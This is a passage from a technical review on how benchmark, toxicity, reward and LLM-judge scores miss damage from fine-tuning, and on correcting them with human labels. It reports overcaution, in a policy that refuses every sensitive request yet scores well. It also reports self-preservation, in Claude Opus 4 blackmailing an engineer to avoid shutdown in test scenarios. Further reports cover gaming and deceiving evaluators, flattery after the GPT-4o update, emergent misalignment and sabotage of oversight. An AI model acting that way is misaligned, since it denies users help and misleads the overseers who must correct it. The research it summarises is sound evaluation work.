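Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models, before and after further training, on 12 tests. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, most of all on questions about culture and general knowledge, while many mathematics answers turned from wrong to right. In a single average, the gains in mathematics would hide the losses in culture. They add that either change may reflect how easily a prompt brings out the knowledge rather than a change in the knowledge itself.

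Not all changed answers are random. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) studied how irrelevant text in the prompt affects eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It split its measurements randomly into halves, and the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the model. If the changes had come from random guessing, the correlation would have been near zero. Preference tuning may affect answers differently, but a team can check its own model the same way by repeating the test.

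Comparing many checkpoints also exaggerates forgetting. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, up to 25% of the questions in a test were answered correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end of training. But if a model solves a problem half the time throughout training, it will almost certainly solve it at one or more of eight checkpoints, and it has an even chance of failing at the last. If it fails, the problem counts as forgotten, although the model's chance of solving it never changed.

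### Wrong keys and memorised answers

Fourteen experts working with Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty, meaning that a question has a wrong official answer, has several correct options or none, or makes no sense without missing context. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere. Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked. Counting only the sound questions raised Llama 3.1 405B's virology score from 57% to 93% and its rank from 16th to joint first.

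These errors matter less when comparing one model before and after tuning, because both versions answer the same faulty questions. If accuracy on the sound questions falls by 2 points and the answers to the faulty ones don't change, the measured fall is 1.87 points. In virology, though, a model's score could fall because it learned correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong.

Memorisation is harder to correct for. In a 2023 study cited by Alzahrani and colleagues, researchers removed parts of MMLU questions and answers and prompted models to fill them in. GPT-4 filled them in correctly for 29% of the prompts when given the source's web address as a hint. Gema and colleagues found that, in law and formal logic, some models matched the official answers to faulty questions at least as often as they matched those to sound questions. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, since a model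 can sometimes guess the official answer to a badly worded question.

If tuning erases some memorised answers, the score falls even though the model reasons as well as before. If the memorised answers survive, the score can stay high even though the model reasons worse. Tuning data that includes MMLU questions would raise the score without adding much ability. New questions on the same subjects are the best protection against these errors because the model can't have seen them.

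### Saturation, and what teams test now

By 2024, MMLU was too easy for current models, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, and Hugging Face replaced the tests on its public leaderboard with harder ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam, reports that leading models score above 90% on MMLU and that this limits what the test can measure. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, so these models have little room left to improve their scores.

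A regression check can miss moderate damage to a model that scores 93% on MMLU, even though the score has plenty of room to fall, because the questions have become too easy. If the probability the model gives the right option drops from 99.9% to 60% after tuning, its answer is still marked correct. Harder questions, on which the right option leads by a small margin, would show the damage sooner.

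Research on what tuning damages now uses a spread of tests. The suite that Thede and colleagues published this year includes the following:

| What the test checks | Tests | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | MMLU-Pro, PopQA, GSM8K, HumanEval | Right answers |
| Harder reasoning | MATH, SuperGPQA | Right answers, quality of reasoning |
| Stability across languages | MGSM, XTREME | Right answers |
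| Following instructions | IFEval, FollowBench | Instructions met |
| Use of software tools | BFCL, MNMS | Right tool, right inputs |
| Long documents | RULER, LongBench-V2 | Right answers |

The whole suite has about 14,500 questions, roughly as many as MMLU, so each test gets about 500. If 3.5% of answers change from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, the paired standard error for 500 questions is 1.1 points. The suite can detect a large loss in an ability that MMLU doesn't test, but it measures each ability less precisely than MMLU measures the narrow one it covers. Thede and colleagues call a relative fall of 1% to 5% "minor", and on a single test many falls of that size will be noise.

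### Right once or right every time

A score based on one answer per question can't show how consistent a model is. Suppose one version of a model always fails the same 10 questions out of 100, and another fails each of 20 questions half the time. Both average 90%, but the first always answers 90 questions correctly and the second only 80, a difference that someone who relies on the model daily would notice.

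*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what models can answer and what they answer consistently. It used questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four variants of one question, and Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on it several times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right on every variant in a family across repeated runs. All five were capable of the tasks, since each solved every family when the best of four tries was counted. Across all 18 models, the best-of-four score exceeded the consistent score by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

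Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from earlier this year had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the set is not a fair sample of easy tasks, and failures on everyday questions should be rarer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and MMLU has no pictures. But the method can be used with any test. Before and after tuning, a team can ask each MMLU question several times, with the options in different orders, and report the share that the model gets right every time.

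### How much loss a level score rules out

Failing to find a significant fall is not evidence that there was none, because a small test may be unable to detect one. Singh's remedy is an equivalence test. The team first states the largest change it would accept, a margin of $m$, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If $p_d$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right, and the true difference is zero, the test needs about

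$$n = \left(\frac{2.93\,\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

questions to have an 80% chance of success. Compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 14% of MMLU questions, which means about 3,000 questions for a margin of 2 points and 12,000 for a margin of 1 point. Singh's own figures are lower, at 2,164 and 8,656, because he uses a factor of 2.49 in place of 2.93. That factor gives an 80% chance of ruling out a loss alone, but only about a 60% chance of ruling out both a loss and a gain, as the test requires. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had stated a margin in advance, and none had released the individual answers that would let a reader check.

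The formula gives a margin of about 11 points for a subject with 100 questions and 0.9 points for the full test. An unchanged score on all 14,042 questions can therefore rule out an average loss of more than about 1 point on four-option questions of this kind, asked and marked in the same way. It can't rule out a larger loss in a single subject, because a fall of 10 points on 100 questions lowers the overall score by only 0.07 points.

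## What can go wrong in a model while all three scores look good?

An unchanged MMLU score rules out a large average loss on one kind of question. A model can also have a high reward score and a low toxicity rate and still have faults that all three scores miss, as some very simple policies show.

### Simple policies that pass

A policy that refuses every request on a sensitive subject, such as drugs or suicide, can look good on all three scores. A refusal is polite, so a toxicity classifier scores it near 0. MMLU marked by letter probabilities gives the model no chance to refuse. The average reward can rise even if refusals are penalised. If 5% of the prompts are on sensitive subjects, refusing them lowers the reward by 1 point each, and tuning adds 0.5 points on all the others, the average goes up by about 0.43, but somebody who asks which painkillers are safe to combine gets no answer.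 A reward model that learned partly from harmlessness judgements may even score the refusals higher than answers.

Newer tests can have the same loophole. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests models for eight kinds of bad behaviour. On four of them, including dangerous and abusive content, a refusal counts as good behaviour, so the paper reports the refusal rate separately, much as Anthropic's system cards report over-refusals.

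A policy that flatters its users does at least as well on all three scores. Reward models often score agreement highly, flattery isn't rude enough to register as toxic, and MMLU questions contain no opinion to agree with. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, produced something close to this policy. They took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the answers in a warmer style meant to preserve their content, and fine-tuned five models on them, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. On four sets of questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

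Standard tests showed almost none of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU, and they refused harmful requests about as often. When three of the models were instead trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, they did roughly as well as before or better, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning and did not report reward or toxicity scores, but a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag friendlier text.

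Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured toxicity before and after preference tuning. They trained four small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's 2022 preference data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO or DPO. Expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, with five continuations per prompt, hardly changed. But the share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by a quarter, and the models revealed private information 12% more often.

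The rise in agreement came mostly from the supervised stage, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to agree with whatever a user says. The same tendency could explain the one clear improvement they found. They asked the models whether various wrong actions were against human morality, and the share of mistaken "no" answers fell from 57% to about 39%. Every action was wrong, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly.

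### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This failure happened publicly when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives much more detail.

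The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that each pass on their own can fail when combined. Suppose the combined reward is 0.5 points lower for a flattering answer than for a frank one, and each of three changes shrinks this penalty by 0.2. Any one change leaves a penalty of 0.3, but all three turn it into a bonus of 0.1. With a KL weight $\tau$ of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of flattery by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, after one change and by $e$, or about 2.7, after all three.

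Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just been added to the reward.

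The only warning came from the experts who try out each model by hand. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the good numbers despite a few people's unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

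The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try models early, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch.

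Neither account gives any scores, so outsiders can't tell how strong the positive results were or how much each change contributed. Neither mentions a toxicity classifier or MMLU. But OpenAI was checking user approval, safety and general ability, the same qualities the three older scores are proxies for, and it had far better tools than most teams have.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Flattery follows from something the reward favours, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear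 with secure code, or with the insecure code presented as educational. So the effect apparently depended not only on the flaws but also on what supplying them without warning implied about the assistant's character.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the result with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Mixed training data with 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause some misalignment. With only 5% bad data, the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test, but a pattern in its internal activations that they associate with a "toxic persona" had already become more active. Another model, which had learned to cheat on real coding problems, also scored 0%, but it deceived users,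 made things up and sabotaged oversight more often than before. The test missed these changes even though it was written to detect misalignment, a purpose that MMLU and toxicity classifiers were not designed for.

The damage is sometimes easy to undo once a team knows about it. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

The experiments by Domingues and colleagues give some idea of whether ordinary monitoring would catch it. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets chosen to cause emergent misalignment. They measured capability on school science, mathematics and instruction following, and had two LLM judges grade the eight behaviours. If $r$ is the share of answers that show a behaviour, they report the change as a fraction of the room that was left for it to get worse:

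$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer now shows the behaviour. The table gives averages over the datasets for six of the models.

| Model | Change in capability, percentage points | Abusive and toxic content ($\Delta$) | Deception ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
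| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 0.311 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | 0.191 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 0.173 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | 0.046 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

A team that watched only capability and toxicity would have seen trouble in both for Ministral, but almost none for Gemma-4-31B. The models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of these prompts before the fine-tuning, so Gemma-4-31B's deception figure of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of between 13 and 23 percentage points, which is still large. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

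The toxicity column may make a real toxicity check look more sensitive than it is, because its prompts target abusive behaviour and the judges read the answers against a written rubric. Perspective scores might have changed less with half-sentences from web pages as prompts.

Low rates of emergent misalignment are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. A judge still called 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers misaligned, while another study had found 4.0% after training on explicitly misaligned code. *Position* concludes that harmless data can cause misalignment too. But the test might flag a few per cent of answers from almost any fine-tuned model, in which case some published effects are smaller than they look.

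### Training on the test

A team that discovers a gap can write a test for it, but the new test can become a target as well. Anthropic had this problem with a set of fictional dilemmas for AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools. In the best-known dilemma, the agent could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the alignment training for that generation of models consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. When Anthropic repeated a small version of this training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in the agent scenarios fell only slightly and soon levelled off, so safety training that worked for a chatbot had carried over poorly to an agent.

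The full report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The obvious remedy, fine-tuning it on some 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in similar situations, lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting the transcripts by the score of Anthropic's own preference model worked even worse, and the team thinks its scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in an agent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant reasoned about its values lowered the rate to 3%, and nearly three times as much of that data lowered it to about 1%.

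The problem was almost gone on this test, but a separate automated audit of a much wider range of behaviour showed no improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none of this training.

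The team got better results by training on quite different data, conversations they wrote in which the user has the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. With 3 million tokens of these, about 1/28 the size of the larger set of dilemmas, the model did equally well on the agent scenarios, and this time its audit results improved too. The scenarios were a fairer test here because the training data did not resemble them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that models can reason about how people evaluate them. This means they can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

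The audit is also an automated measure, and Anthropic built it. Kutasov and colleagues say that a 0% result on their scenarios does not guarantee safety in others.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Adding more safety benchmarks helps less than one might expect if they mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on a few dozen language models. They collected each model's results on 12 general tests, including MMLU, put every test on the same scale, and found the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differed most:

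$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised result on test $j$, and the weights $v_j$ come from principal component analysis. This single number accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then computed the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark oriented so that a higher score meant a safer model.

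| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answer quality, graded by an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answer quality, by users' votes | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

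For comparison, the general tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are about as good at measuring general ability as the tests made for that purpose. A developer could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The negative figure for sycophancy means that the more capable models of 2024 were more sycophantic, so a higher MMLU score, if anything, suggested more sycophancy.

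MT-Bench measures answer quality, as a reward model does, and its scores largely track MMLU scores. If reward scores do too, a gain in reward and a gain on MMLU are partly the same evidence counted twice.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer, whatever the reason. The correlations also come from models that ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and they would probably be weaker among models of similar ability. But a better score on such a benchmark doesn't show that safety work caused the improvement. To show that, a team would have to compare its model with others that are equally capable.

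### Were the scores only ever alarms?

Defenders of the three scores can reply that the scores are meant to detect particular failures, not to certify that a model is safe. The toxicity rate is meant to detect open abuse, MMLU a ruined model, and a held-out reward score a training run that has gone off course, and all three do this with little effort. This reply is partly right. InstructGPT's losses on public tests were real, and in the table of fine-tuned models above, abusive content rose in five of the six, though only slightly in Gemma-4-31B.

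But silence from an alarm is informative only about faults that would set it off. Suppose that 10% of a team's candidate models have some serious fault, that at least one score would reveal it with probability $s$, and that there are no false alarms. If all the scores look good, the chance that a candidate has the fault is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s) + 0.9}$$

For open abuse, $s$ might be 0.99, which lowers the chance to 0.1%, while for flattery it might be 0.05, which only lowers the chance to 9.5%. If a team rejects every candidate that sets off an alarm, it ends up with fewer bad models, but those that remain have the faults its scores miss.

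Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, distinguishes between failures that the right test of the available data could have revealed and failures that no available signal could reveal. The GPT-4o update was a failure of the first kind, since tests for sycophancy already existed. So was a case she cites of an AI agent whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 through five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its output shrank by a factor of 6.5.

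The argument that these scores are useful as alarms is weakest for the reward score, because the policy is trained directly to raise it. Teams also count a higher reward in a model's favour, so a team that picks the highest-scoring of several candidates may well pick one that flatters users.

Developers also don't limit themselves to using the scores as warnings. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Results on the clear questions have a 0.77 correlation with general ability, yet Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind citing them as a safety metric. OpenAI came closer to using scores as warnings when it promised, after the rollback, that a bad result or a tester's doubts could stop a launch even if the A/B tests looked good.

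## How can an automated score be checked and corrected against human judgement?

A developer who doubts an automated score can have people label a few hundred of the scored outputs. Comparing the labels with the scores shows how often the scores are wrong and in which direction. The developer can then correct the scores for the many thousands of outputs that nobody has read. How much this helps depends on how accurate the scores are and how common the fault being measured is, and it may hardly help for rare faults.

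### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose that a share $\theta$ of a model's outputs is toxic. A classifier's specificity is the share of harmless texts that it passes, or 1 minus its false positive rate. Its flags come partly from toxic texts, which it catches at the rate of its sensitivity, and partly from false alarms:

$$\text{flagged rate} = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

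Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for LLM judges and traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it for screening tests.

In the earlier example of false alarms, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flagged 2.39% of texts when only 0.5% were toxic. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.5%. Small changes in the specificity change the result a lot, as the table shows for the same flagged rate of 2.39%.

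| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 98.2% | 0.75% |
| 98.0% | 0.50% |
| 97.8% | 0.24% |
| 97.6% | below zero |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the specificity halves the estimate, because most flags are false alarms when toxic text is rare. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 0.57%.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes many labels. With 1,000 harmless texts labelled by people, the 95% interval for a specificity of 98% runs from about 97.1% to 98.9%, and the estimated toxicity rate could fall anywhere from zero to 1.6%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 percentage points would take about 19,000 harmless texts.

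Ignoring the classifier can give a more precise estimate. If people read 1,000 random outputs and count the toxic ones, they should find about five, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 percentage points either way. Using the same 1,000 labels to correct the classifier gives an interval of 1.1 points either way, even if the classifier has scored millions of other texts.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is better than a simple human count. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its accuracy must be above about 85%, and neither kind of answer can be rare. At 90% accuracy, for example, the true share of good answers must lie between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough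 on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test.

### Why the error rates must be measured again after tuning

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to measure a classifier's error rates once and reuse them for every later version of its language model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the true proportion of good texts changes, as long as the error rates depend only on whether a text is actually good or bad.

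Tuning can easily change a classifier's error rates, because it changes the text that the classifier scores. Welbl and colleagues found that most of the high-scoring texts from their strongly detoxified models were false alarms, many of them on particular subjects. If a tuned model writes more about those subjects, the classifier's specificity falls.

Suppose that tuning cuts the true toxicity rate from 2% to 0.5% but also lowers the classifier's specificity from 98% to 97%, with sensitivity still at 80%. The flagged rate falls only from 3.56% to 3.39%. A team that corrects the second figure with the old specificity estimates the true rate at 1.8% and concludes that tuning barely reduced toxicity.

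*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reused error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler had LLM judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, where the answer key gives the true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected with shared error rates | Prediction-powered estimate |
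|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, favoured Qwen, and the correction made the error much worse. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the correction divides the raw gap between them by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33.

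Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. A team can't rely on this warning alone. On mathematics, the difference in J was within the margin of error, but the shared correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were nearly tied.

### Prediction-powered inference

The last column of the table comes from a refinement of a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It skips the error rates and measures the average difference between the automated score and the human one. A team would use it as follows:

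1. Run the automated scorer on a large random sample of the model's outputs.
2. Have people label a separate, smaller random sample from the same model, and run the scorer on that sample too.
3. Work out how far the scorer's average differs from the human average on the small sample.
4. Subtract that difference from the scorer's average on the large sample.

Suppose that an LLM judge accepts 80% of 50,000 answers. In a labelled sample of 500, the judge accepts 79% and people accept 71%. The judge is 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 72%. With $Y$ for the human labels and $f$ for the automated scores, the general form is

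$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{large}} - \bar{f}_{\text{small}}\big)$$

The steps above use a weight $\lambda$ of 1. With a weight of 0, the estimate is the human average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the scorer is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. The scores don't have to be yes-or-no verdicts, so a team could use a reward score to estimate an average human rating more precisely.

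Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the scorer is, but their basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled samples are drawn at random from the same source, and that nobody used the labelled examples to build the scorer. A team therefore can't use labels from last month's checkpoint to correct the scores of this week's.

The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human and automated scores. With the best weight and a very large automated sample, the variance of the estimate is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the human average. Suppose that 30% of answers are bad and a judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.60, and 1,000 human labels combined with the automated scores give the same precision as about 2,500 human labels alone. For the classifier in the toxicity example, $\rho^2$ is only 0.13, so 1,000 labels give the precision of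 about 1,150. The best weight for that classifier is about 0.17, and a weight of 1 would make the interval twice as wide as the one from a simple human count.

### Two methods for imperfect judges

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a pass-or-fail test for a developer who has to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit. The test calculates the share of outputs the automated judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit, then lowers that figure to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

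Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. The judge would then flag 30% of answers from a model at the limit (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). If the team has 10,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, a quarter of them failures, the model passes at the usual 5% risk of error only if the judge flags less than 26.4% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 20.5%. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model with a failure rate of 24% could pass. With the 200 labels alone, the observed failure rate would have to be below 20%, so the judge adds almost nothing in this case.

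Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing the error rates the "oracle gap". They tested the method on toxicity classifiers and on the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. It kept the risk of passing a bad model near 5%, and when the judge was reliable, it approved more good models than human-only testing did. Prediction-powered methods usually approved even more good models, especially with poor judges. The new test's advantage is that it shows how good a judge must be to be worth using.

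Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control this risk in finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. They accept that the test may be imprecise with very few labels or very rare failures, which is when developers would most want a guarantee. The test also assumes that the human labels are correct and that developers did not use the same labels to choose their judge.

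*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, aims to get more out of a small number of human labels. It estimates the failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate together, by finding the combination that makes all the observed labels most likely. Many combinations fit the judge's verdicts equally well. If the judge catches 90% of failures and flags 34% of all answers, it could be that 30% of answers are failures and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, or that 20% are failures and it wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. Human labels help to decide between these combinations, but with few labels the estimate can still be implausible.

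Shen and colleagues restrict each of the judge's rates to a range that, given the human labels, has a 75% chance of containing the true value. For example, if the judge caught 32 of 40 labelled failures, they restrict its sensitivity to between about 0.71 and 0.86. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered and similar methods, roughly the same reduction as adding 10% more labels. A version that splits the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce, roughly the same as adding 40% more labels.

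A 75% range can bias the result because it will often miss the true value. Shen and colleagues prove that if the judge's rates are fixed at wrong values, the bias remains however much data the team collects. They also show that the false positive rate matters most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a small error in the false positive rate biases the result 199 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. Their theory doesn't cover ranges estimated from the same labels as the failure rate, so the evidence for the full method is experimental.

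### Human comparisons during a training run

Since a reward score has no true rate to estimate, a team needs to check whether people still prefer the policy's answers as the score rises. It can do this by having people judge several checkpoints from the same training run.

The checkpoints should be spaced by KL divergence rather than training time. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward varies smoothly with the square root of the divergence, so checkpoints at equal steps in the square root, such as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats, are a sensible choice. At each checkpoint, the policy and the reference model answer the same new prompts, and raters pick the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. If the policy's win rate stops rising while its reward score keeps rising, the run has probably passed its best point.

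With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Measuring five checkpoints this precisely takes 5,000 comparisons. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and took about nine minutes to judge a program. At those speeds, 5,000 judgements take 250 hours for passages and 750 hours for programs. The passage raters earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so 5,000 passage judgements would cost between $7,500 and $15,000. Comparing two answers may well take longer than judging one.

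That is enough to detect a collapse in quality but not to find the exact peak. For an 80% chance of telling a 62% win rate from a 59% one, a team needs about 4,200 comparisons at each of the two checkpoints. Comparing the two checkpoints' answers directly needs fewer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better checkpoint would win about 53% of the time, which some 2,000 comparisons would be enough to detect. A team can therefore start with a few widely spaced checkpoints and then compare neighbours around the apparent peak. It should test the winner on fresh prompts, since the highest win rate is probably partly due to luck.

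### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat human judgement as the truth, but people often disagree. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement between their toxicity raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The raters' agreement score was 0.48, so they disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Welbl and colleagues call this fair agreement and expect some disagreement to remain even with better definitions.

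Careless mistakes by raters matter most for rare faults. If 0.5% of texts are toxic and raters wrongly call 1% of the harmless ones toxic, a classifier perfectly corrected to match their labels will give an estimated toxicity rate of about 1.5%. Using the majority label from several raters reduces these mistakes, but it does not settle what counts as toxic when the raters have different standards.

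Tuning a language model can change how often people misjudge its outputs, just as it can change a classifier's error rate. Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, the other to write programs. Raters judged whether the outputs were correct, and Wen and colleagues checked these judgements against known answers and full sets of software tests. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs.

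| Task and reward | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

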